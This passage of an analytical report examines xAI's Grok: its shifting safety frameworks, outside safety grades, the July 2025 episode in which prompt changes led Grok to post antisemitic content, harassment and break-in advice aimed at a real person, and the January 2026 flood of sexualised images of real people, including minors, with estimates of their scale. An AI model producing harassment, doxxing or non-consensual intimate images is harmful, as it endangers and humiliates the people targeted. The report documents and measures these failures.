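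### New laws, new frameworks

xAI's next framework bears the date 30 December 2025, two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. xAI declared that the document, now called the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, complied with the Act, and adopted its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

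Both numerical limits stayed the same, and xAI could still release a model that exceeded them. The main additions were procedural. The staff responsible for each risk would carry out periodic audits, and before using a model widely inside the company, xAI would check it for dangers such as evading oversight.

A larger revision took effect on 30 June 2026 and followed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI (2026) now named four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which means using a persuasive model to cause harm on a large scale. The company promised to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and to report serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it.

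| Framework | Severe risks | Numerical limits | If a model exceeds a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use; loss of control | Placeholders with examples, such as lying on under 50% of MASK questions | Safeguards count as inadequate, but benefits may outweigh the risk |
| August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Under 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered; under 1 in 2 on MASK | No fixed response; benefits may outweigh the risk |
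| December 2025 | As in August, including catastrophic risk under California law | As in August | As in August |
| June 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | None | No numerical limit to exceed; xAI releases a model only if it judges the risks acceptable |

The June framework contains the firmest rule of the four. xAI "will only proceed" with a model if it finds the risks acceptable. It dropped the clause about benefits, but it also dropped both numbers. The framework mentions thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving any of them, so outsiders can no longer check, as they could in 2025, whether a model exceeds xAI's limit. Under the 2026 rule, a model above the old limit would comply as long as xAI called the risk acceptable.

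xAI's limit of 1 in 20 for restricted biology and chemistry questions was still in force in April 2026, but it was hard to check whether Grok 4.20 met it. xAI reported only that the model's filter refused "almost all" direct requests on those subjects, and gave no figure to compare with the limit.

The timing of these documents fits the growth explanation better than the branding one. xAI published a draft when a summit deadline arrived and new frameworks when California and the EU introduced legal duties, but it missed the deadline it had set for itself. A company would act this way if it wrote safety policies because not having them would now hurt its business. This is weak evidence, though, because rivals were updating their frameworks for the same laws.

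### The harms that no framework covers

Grok became notorious in January 2026 because users had it undress real people in photographs. None of the four frameworks mentions non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or harassment. Under the frameworks, xAI did not measure or set limits for any of them.

The nearest thing to a safeguard is xAI's "basic refusal policy". Under the 2025 frameworks, models were to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. The broader June 2026 wording covers intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Either version might apply to a user who says he wants to humiliate a classmate. But a user who just uploads her photograph and asks for different clothes hasn't stated any such intent, even though the resulting picture is what harms her.

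xAI was not unusual in leaving these subjects out. The Seoul commitments asked for frameworks on severe risks, and in that context companies have mostly taken "severe" to mean mass casualties or the loss of control over AI. There is a case for keeping such documents narrow, since a policy that tries to cover everything from nerve gas to insults may do none of it well. A developer can deal with everyday misuse elsewhere, as OpenAI did in GPT-5's system card.

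xAI's model cards did less to fill the gap. The Grok 4.20 card came out in April 2026, three months after the undressing of people on X had become a scandal. In it xAI explained that on X and on Grok's own website the model could create pictures with a tool called Grok Imagine. The card then assessed only text. It did include AgentHarm, so xAI was testing for some harassment that its framework left out.

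The next model cards were longer, but not mainly because of safety. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes its primary purpose as detailing what the model could do, and coding, office work and engineering take up most of the first 27 pages. The safety sections that follow include one on child safety, a subject absent from the frameworks, but the table of contents lists none on intimate images of adults or on harassment. Five days after publication, xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and MASK, and recorded the corrections at the front of the card, which is good practice.

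In its 2025 frameworks, xAI gave Grok's presence on X as an example of how it reduced risk, because staff could watch the chatbot's public conversations and respond rapidly to problems. It repeated this on 30 December 2025, just before the wave of AI-generated undressing images on X. The example looks worse in hindsight because public conversations, while making abuse easier to notice, also show abusive pictures to an audience before anyone at the company has noticed them.

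xAI's published safety framework didn't cover this misuse, so the episode isn't evidence that the company broke it. xAI could have followed the framework fully and still sold a product that undressed strangers in photographs. This is evidence that a safety framework, even one a company fully obeys, is a poor guide to whether a chatbot protects the people whose photographs it edits.

In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, tested Grok for some of these neglected harms and judged it unsafe for teenagers. It cited weak guardrails, poor identification of users under 18 and frequent sexual and violent material. It also faulted ChatGPT for Teens, so xAI was not the only company to get a poor result.

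### How independent graders compare the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest comparison of safety practice. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts examined evidence on nine companies and graded them from A to F in six areas. The table shows the overall result and the three areas most relevant to this report.

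| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | D |
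| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

xAI had been fourth of eight in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with a score of 1.17. The fall from fourth place to seventh sounds dramatic, but the companies from fourth to eighth had been within 0.19 points of one another. The drop in xAI's own score, by almost half, is more informative. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December 2025, before the scandal over undressing. The institute had by July added two indicators to that area, on major incidents and military use, so the two editions are not exactly comparable.

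In explaining xAI's grade on current harms, the reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced CSAM on a large scale and had digitally undressed people, including minors. On safety frameworks, they credited xAI with some useful analysis of threats, but called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no named person or body had the authority to act on them. They found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

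The institute collected its evidence for these grades up to 3 June 2026, before xAI's latest framework took effect. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did. Several of the graded areas reward disclosure directly, and in the others reviewers can find little to credit when a company publishes little. Because poor documentation contributed to the overall score, the score is not independent proof that poorly documented models are unsafe. The F for current harms is better evidence on misuse because it rests partly on safety tests and recorded incidents, though that area also covers matters such as privacy and military work.

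xAI has said little in answer to its critics beyond Hendrycks's denial. On its website, in xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company describes itself as committed to safety and states that it publishes detailed model cards for each of its frontier models. Grok 4 had no card for its first six weeks. Criticism from people with ties to competitors has continued as well: WIRED reported that former OpenAI employees had co-founded one of the groups behind a letter warning that xAI's safety record could complicate how investors saw SpaceX.

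The better-graded companies were meanwhile weakening their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the main finding of the July index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisers. Reviewers found that published thresholds were rarely numerical across the industry, so xAI's 2025 frameworks had been more specific than most on this point.

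The leading American developers nevertheless told the public much more about their testing than xAI did, and by mid-2026 the gap in grades was wide. But grades did not consistently match marketing. Mistral and DeepSeek did not make opposition to "woke" AI their selling point, yet they scored below xAI, and neither had published a safety framework.

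## 2025: changes to Grok's political instructions and the abuse that followed

xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025 come closer to an experiment than safety frameworks and outside grades, which are indirect evidence about a product. Grok's account on X, @grok, replies publicly when users tag it, so anyone could compare its replies before and after a change.

### February and May: changes made without approval

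In February, about a week after the release of Grok 3, X users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok briefly stopped using such sources. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the company removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. He blamed an employee hired from OpenAI who had changed the prompt without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said Musk was not involved.

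This change restricted political information and put nobody in danger. If anything, it made Grok more filtered, to the benefit of the company's owner.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered Grok's prompt on X so that it would give "a specific response on a political topic", in the words of an xAI statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated posts. By the following day xAI had reversed the change, which it called "unauthorized". It said someone had got around its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and it promised extra checks and public system prompts. Grok also questioned how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same change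 was responsible.

Both episodes concern opinion, but they also reveal a weakness in Grok's safeguards. By xAI's own account, someone changed Grok's instructions without permission twice in three months, the second time despite a review process. If a company relies on a system prompt to prevent misuse, anyone who can edit the prompt can weaken that protection.

### Two changes in July

In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two separate changes to its instructions followed.

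xAI made the first openly. On the evening of Sunday 6 July it added lines to the public prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective views in the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reported. The claims had to be substantiated. The May version had gone less far, only warning Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025).

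The New York Times later measured the political effect by asking Grok 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research group, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok avoided answering under the 16 May prompt because it lacked "neutral statistics", but took a position under the 6 July prompt. The Times concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the right, according to The Decoder.

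The second change took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July and was live for 16 hours. According to xAI, an update to the code behind @grok restored some retired ("deprecated") instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what was already in the post.

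### 8 July 2025

In a widely viewed thread on 8 July, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account, and accused its owner of "gleefully celebrating" the deaths of white children in floods in Texas, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It gave her the surname Steinberg and added "Every damn time". When a user asked what that meant, Grok replied that people with such names "often pop up in extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety", according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement. CBS News reported that after users pointed out it had the wrong person, Grok admitted the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation, about Steinberg, who seems not to exist.

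Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and later defended the name as "pure satire". It wrote that if it could worship any deity, it would choose Hitler, according to *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal article. Maginative reported that Grok insulted Polish politicians and President Erdogan of Turkey, and that Turkey blocked some of its posts.

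Will Stancil is a Minnesota lawyer and political commentator who often argues with racists on X. Users asked Grok for descriptions of him being raped or murdered, and it wrote them. Stancil told The Minnesota Star Tribune that he had counted hundreds of such posts by the end of the day (*Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok*, 2025). When one user asked how to break into his home, Grok gave detailed instructions, suggested tools and estimated when he would be asleep, and the posts were still online the next morning, according to The Independent. Less than a month earlier, a gunman had killed the Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman and her husband in their house.

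Grok's praise for Hitler and its remarks about Jewish surnames were hateful opinions. They may have done a lot of harm, but a broad US ban on hateful, legal speech by AI tools would be unconstitutional, according to the Stanford law professor Nate Persily, interviewed in The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is’* (2025). The posts about Stancil were misuse in the sense used here, because users who wished him ill asked for help in frightening him, and in one case in reaching him, and Grok provided it.

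The Steinberg thread combined bigotry about a surname with a made-up accusation attached to a real account, whose owner then had to face anyone who believed it. Persily thought a judge might hold a developer responsible for this kind of defamation. Even if a company writes separate rules for opinion and harassment, a single post can break both.

### How an instruction about tone can undo a refusal

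Only one of the three retired instructions mentioned politics, and none mentioned Jews, Hitler, violence or Stancil, yet they affected far more than Grok's politics.

Before Grok writes a reply on X, it receives the system prompt, the earlier posts in the thread and the user's request. Its training inclines it to refuse some requests, but the prompt and the thread also influence its reply. Suppose a user in a thread full of jokes about hurting Stancil asks for another one. The prompt includes instructions to match the thread's tone, sound human and keep the exchange engaging. A polite refusal would clash with the brutal tone and end the exchange, and it would probably sound like a machine. All three instructions therefore count against refusing, even though none of them is an instruction to answer harmful requests.

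xAI reached a similar conclusion after experimenting with the prompt. It found that the instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It singled out the one about tone, which made Grok follow earlier posts instead of "refusing to respond to unsavory requests".

Outside researchers have found the same pattern in ordinary use. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok on X between March and October 2025. A program flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, and three people read each flagged reply to see what had led to it. Usually the user had asked Grok to play a character, or had been abusive and received similar language in return. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, which replied with a correct explanation full of obscenities.

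These figures help explain how the failures happen but are a poor guide to their frequency. The program flagged no threats and no attacks on anyone's identity, although the period included 8 July. xAI had deleted many of the worst posts, and the researchers sampled only some conversations, with fewer from July than from most months. They describe their rate as a lower bound.

Grok still adapted to its users a year later, though more mildly. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), a researcher simulated users who revealed their views on abortion and later asked about gun control. In July 2026, Grok was the only assistant tested whose answers on guns matched the user's side on abortion. The test covered only political opinions, but the behavior resembles the mirroring that xAI blamed for the posts of 8 July. Experiments have found that training on narrow sets of examples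 can have similarly broad effects.

### An engineering fault, users' prodding or an attempt to be less "woke"

In its apology, posted late on 11 July, xAI described an engineering fault. This explains the timing well, since the posts came within hours of the update. xAI says it removed the retired code and rebuilt the system to prevent more abuse. But the fault doesn't explain the wording of the instructions, which somebody at xAI must once have written for Grok to use. The one about offending the politically correct closely resembles a line the company had deliberately added the day before.

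Musk blamed users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This is partly true, since people did ask for the posts about Stancil. But Stancil had already raised the best objection when he asked Grok why it would now write rape fantasies for racist accounts when it had refused two days earlier. He had the same enemies as before, but Grok's instructions had changed in those two days. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

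Grok told Stancil, as a third explanation, that Musk had "dialed back the woke filters". This is poor evidence, because a chatbot's account of how its engineers have changed it is unreliable and may repeat what people are posting. Musk's promise in June and the lines of 6 July are better evidence. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing the company, also alleges in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026) that the cause was clumsy instructions meant to correct a perceived "bias". On 13 July, after the apology, Musk was still complaining that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing material, much less right-wing material and little in between.

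The wish for a less "woke" chatbot cannot explain everything either. The political instructions of 6 July had been in place for more than a day when the retired instructions came back. In the Times's test, the 6 July instructions moved Grok's answers to the right, which is very different from helping someone break into a house. However, the reporters asked survey questions and did not test violent requests.

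The three explanations are largely compatible. The fault probably determined when Grok's behaviour changed, users chose Stancil as a target, and xAI wrote the instructions because it wanted a blunter and more entertaining chatbot. Those instructions bear on whether branding or growth is the underlying cause of weak safeguards. The instruction not to fear offending the politically correct restates the anti-woke slogan, while any social network might want its chatbot to "keep it engaging". xAI put most of the blame on the instruction to match a post's tone, which supports the growth explanation. But the company had a reason to avoid blaming its own slogan, and its statement gave no separate results for each instruction.

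Grok was still calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI removed the instructions. Willison (2025) explains that the newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts and gave that name. When users asked for its opinion on a topic, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt again to tell Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis".

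### How Grok compared with its rivals afterwards

Most of the reports from 8 July covered only Grok, and one bad day does not show how a chatbot normally behaves. The largest comparison since then is *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, after xAI's repair. They asked survey and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and gave the models documents to summarise and images to interpret. They wrote their requests as an average user might, not as someone trying to cause trouble.

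Grok came last in the ADL's test of how well chatbots counter antisemitism, with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. Meta's Llama scored 31, according to JNS. Grok detected bias at a high rate in survey questions but scored zero in some other parts of the test, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. It could evidently recognise an antisemitic claim when asked about it directly, but would not necessarily object to one elsewhere.

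The index measures how well a model spots and rebuts hateful ideas, so it mostly tests the model's opinions. A model can lose points for summarising a hateful document without criticism, even if the user wanted only a summary. ADL also counts some anti-Zionist statements as antisemitic, which many people dispute. The gap between 21 and 80 is too wide to dismiss on these grounds, but the index doesn't measure how readily Grok would help someone harass a neighbour.

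Grok's rivals have failed tests of this sort too. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people into things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any jailbreaking. A company can therefore have a serious gap in its safeguards without selling its chatbot as unfiltered.

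Tests of whether chatbots disclose home addresses come closer to misuse, because a stalker or an angry stranger can act on the answer. In December 2025 Harrison Dupré described one such test in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. Reporters gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, often with just the word "address". Grok returned correct current home addresses for ten of them and old ones for seven more. It often added phone numbers or relatives' names and addresses unasked. It refused outright once, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests.

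Much of this information is already on the web in the databases of companies that collect personal records, but those databases are crowded and confusing. Grok matched a name to a house, an employer and a family for the user. xAI's terms of service forbid "violating a person's privacy", yet its model card did not list requests for personal information among the harmful requests its filters should reject.

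Futurism reported that in another test that month, Grok wrote an "action plan" for following a classmate around campus and gave step-by-step advice on stalking a former partner.

Later evidence on private details is less damning for Grok. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots for his own phone number in May 2026. ChatGPT supplied an old number and, when he asked, an old address. Grok refused to give the number even after he claimed that it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Gemini and Perplexity also refused, after less dramatic appeals. One reporter asking about one name can't establish that xAI had fixed the problem, but the result does suggest that the ranking from December was not permanent. In a test by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), four of Grok's rivals refused to give "someone's home address", but this adds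 little because the tester didn't name anyone, so they had no address to look up.

Common Sense Media judged Grok unsafe for teenagers in a broader assessment, *Grok and @grok on X* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, testers used accounts set to ages 13 to 17 and avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers would not know. In Kids Mode, Grok told a cruel joke about obese people when an account set to age 14 asked for one. It also advised a tester on how to make teachers cry. Common Sense Media gave examples of failures but did not report how often they occurred or test rival chatbots, so the assessment cannot show whether Grok was worse than ChatGPT.

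Testers found that the @grok account on X had looser guardrails than the Grok app. The account allowed more abuse and stereotypes, and often ended its replies with a question to keep users talking. Both versions came from the same company and carried the same slogan, so branding alone can't explain the difference. The difference fits the growth explanation, because the company has more to gain from provoking replies on a social network than in an app.

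## August 2025 to June 2026: sexual images of real people, and how they were counted

In August 2025, a month after Grok's posts about Will Stancil, xAI introduced Spicy mode. Users of Grok's website could now generate adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms. Adarsh (2025), in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images*, described Spicy mode as a paid feature of xAI's video generator and called the result "a clear case of cyberflashing", which means showing people sexual images they did not ask for.

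The scandal of the following winter began in another part of the product, the @grok account on X. The account typically refused to make nudes but would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

During December, users increasingly asked @grok to undress people. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reported. xAI had promised such a feature a year earlier, using a cat as its example. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

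Between 31 December and 8 January Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. These totals come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis using data from a company that collects posts on X. The new feature and Musk's pictures came too close together to tell from these totals how much each contributed to the fourteenfold rise.

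Some of the people in the pictures were famous, but many were not. *Grok Unleashed*, a data report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a costume. Other users then asked Grok in the same thread to undress or degrade the teenagers, and it complied. Sometimes the main purpose was to humiliate. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that Grok added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

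### How four steps became one

Programs that undress people in photographs, often called "nudify" apps, existed before Grok could do it. Fontana and colleagues divide the use of such an app into four steps: finding a tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph of the target, making the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Each step takes some effort, and the user may stop between making the picture and publishing it.

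On X, the photograph is often already in the target's own post. The user replies to the post, tags @grok and describes the change, and Grok publishes the altered picture in the same thread, so the user doesn't have to find a photograph, make the fake and publish it in separate steps.

In Bouchaud's collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January, 95% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person who tagged Grok had not written the original post. These figures include harmless requests, such as fact checks, but the undressing also took place in replies to other people's posts. A fake that appears under a woman's own photograph can reach her followers at once, and she may well find it in her notifications.

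Ordinary moderation works poorly against newly generated images. X's reports to the European Union on the risks of its service mention hashes, digital fingerprints that let X recognise intimate images someone has already registered and block further copies. An image Grok has just made has no hash on file, so this safeguard cannot catch it until the harm has begun.

But because the same group of companies ran both the image generator and the social network, it could have checked every picture before publishing it. Social networks normally have no control over what nudify apps produce.

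The counts below cover what @grok published on X. They leave out most private use of Grok's website and app, where the pictures were often more explicit.

### The restrictions of January 2026

For several days the only apologies came from Grok. Its account posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). Grok also generated an apology for a sexualised picture it had made on 28 December of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that a user had asked Grok to write this second apology and that xAI had said nothing.

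By 6 January, Grok faced a backlash from governments around the world (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). X then restricted the feature twice within a week. Accounts of the dates differ by a day, probably because of time zones.

| Date | What X restricted | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying subscribers could have @grok make or edit images | Subscribers could still undress people; Grok's website and app were unaffected |
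| 14 or 15 January | @grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country; X also blocked newly generated images of this kind where they were illegal | Grok's website and app still produced sexual images of real people |

The first restriction limited who could request images from Grok but did not change which images it would generate. Futurism noted that users could still make such images if they paid. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of @grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users' requests had stayed the same, the paywall would have cut the number of images by 78% without changing the share of verified users' images that were abusive.

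The second restriction limited what the pictures could show. That evening Musk wrote on X that when a user had turned on adult content, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, "not real ones", to the standard of an R-rated film. Popular AI (2026) reproduced the post in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

Under this rule xAI could keep Spicy mode and still stop the undressing. It could have adopted the rule in August, when it launched the mode, or in December, when it opened photo editing to X's users.

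PBS reported that the new limits had not stopped the standalone Grok Imagine app from generating explicit images. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, said people had also used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

The growth explanation predicts this order of events. xAI limited sexual images only after governments intervened, and it started with a measure that brought in subscribers.

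### Three counts of the flood

The Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, and another judged whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images were probably sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted over the full nine days gives 1.8 million. The estimate is deliberately conservative and excludes images of men.

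The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used a smaller sample and a broader definition. It drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if a man, woman or child was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, the total for the whole period would be about 3 million.

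CCDH also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X, which gives an estimate of 23,338. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported this as one such image every 41 seconds, and the arithmetic is easy to check:

11 days × 86,400 seconds = 950,400 seconds

950,400 ÷ 23,338 ≈ 41 seconds

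The division is correct, but the result is an average. Grok's output rose steeply on 31 December, so the gaps were probably longer before that date and shorter afterwards. The estimate is also based on only 101 pictures. Another random sample of the same size could have contained 85 or 115, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age from a picture could widen that range.

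AI Forensics made the earliest of the three counts. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of the images as showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud confirmed the proportions by checking 100 images by hand, and warned that the collection was not exhaustive.

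AI Forensics also reported that 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, most of whom were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud went through these images by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in bikinis or transparent clothes. CCDH found more than three times that number of images of children in a sample of the same size, but it looked at a later period and its definition included sexual poses, so the two results do not contradict each other.

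None of the three counts measured consent. An image could count as sexualised even if it showed an invented woman in a bikini, or if a user had made it from a photograph of herself. The totals are therefore not exact counts of NCII. There is still little doubt about the scale, because Bouchaud's data show that people mostly prompted Grok in replies to other people's posts, and many victims complained, including a woman who wrote on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission".

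Estimates from the same weeks differ widely. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. CCDH's figures work out at 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it observed and called its estimate conservative, so its figure is not a total for X.

The researcher Genevieve Oh followed @grok for 24 hours and found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour. According to TechSpot, Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, the highest share in any of these studies. Together, the two figures imply a total of about 7,900 images an hour, whereas the Times's total works out at about 20,000 an hour. Oh either studied a quieter day or did not capture everything Grok posted.

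The Times worked independently of CCDH, used a narrower definition, and still found 1.8 million images. The second count is useful because a sceptic might discount the estimate from CCDH, a campaigning organisation that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. For comparison, the Times noted that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The difference is large even allowing for the extra work a video takes.

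### What Grok still produced

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January. The share of @grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to less than 10%. X did not announce its second restriction until this measurement was ending, so either the company had already begun to block such requests, or the paying users who remained were asking for different things. AI Forensics thought safeguards were the more likely reason, and a change in users alone would have had to be very large to cause this drop.

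A week later, the Times similarly found that Grok largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis but still put them in other close-fitting clothes.

Grok's private chatbot behaved much worse. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, gave it photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the images. This was a sensible way to test abusive-sounding requests, because everyone pictured was taking part.

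In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) from Reuters reporters, according to the Reuters report that the Irish Examiner carried in February as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The reporters had told Grok in 31 of those 45 cases that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. When they tried again on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

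Of the 24 requests that produced no sexualised image of the right person, only seven led to a refusal message calling the request inappropriate. Others ended in an error, no response or a picture of somebody else.

Reuters gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama requests identical or nearly identical to those it gave Grok, and all three declined every time. This is the most useful comparison available for sexual images because it covers several companies' products using essentially the same requests. The result makes it unlikely that weak safeguards were simply an industry-wide problem.

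Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or sex acts, so its test can't show how Grok would have handled those requests. Reuters also did not publish separate results for men and women. This may matter, because Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes another test from around the same time in which Grok still undressed men. If Grok protected women better by then, testing with six men and three women would make its safeguards look weaker than they were for women, who were most of the victims.

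Fontana and colleagues produced the most careful measurement of @grok after the restrictions. X had refused their request for research data, so they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's public replies at random times every day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Each visit captured about twenty recent conversations. The accounts collected roughly two million conversations in total, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok. The researchers could analyse only 50,041 of these, because the images in the rest had disappeared.

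An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied one. A human reviewer checked them all and confirmed 1,526, so more than two in five flags were wrong. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those leaves 1,469 conversations and lowers the share of the total from 3.05% to 2.94%.

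Three of the researchers separately labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged, to check whether it was overlooking abuse. They mostly agreed with one another, and the model had missed very few cases. One person did the full review, to spare others from seeing the images, so that person's idea of "intimate" affects the result. The missing pictures also add doubt, since X may have removed some of them for breaking its rules. Even if every missing picture had been abusive, the share would have been below 6%.

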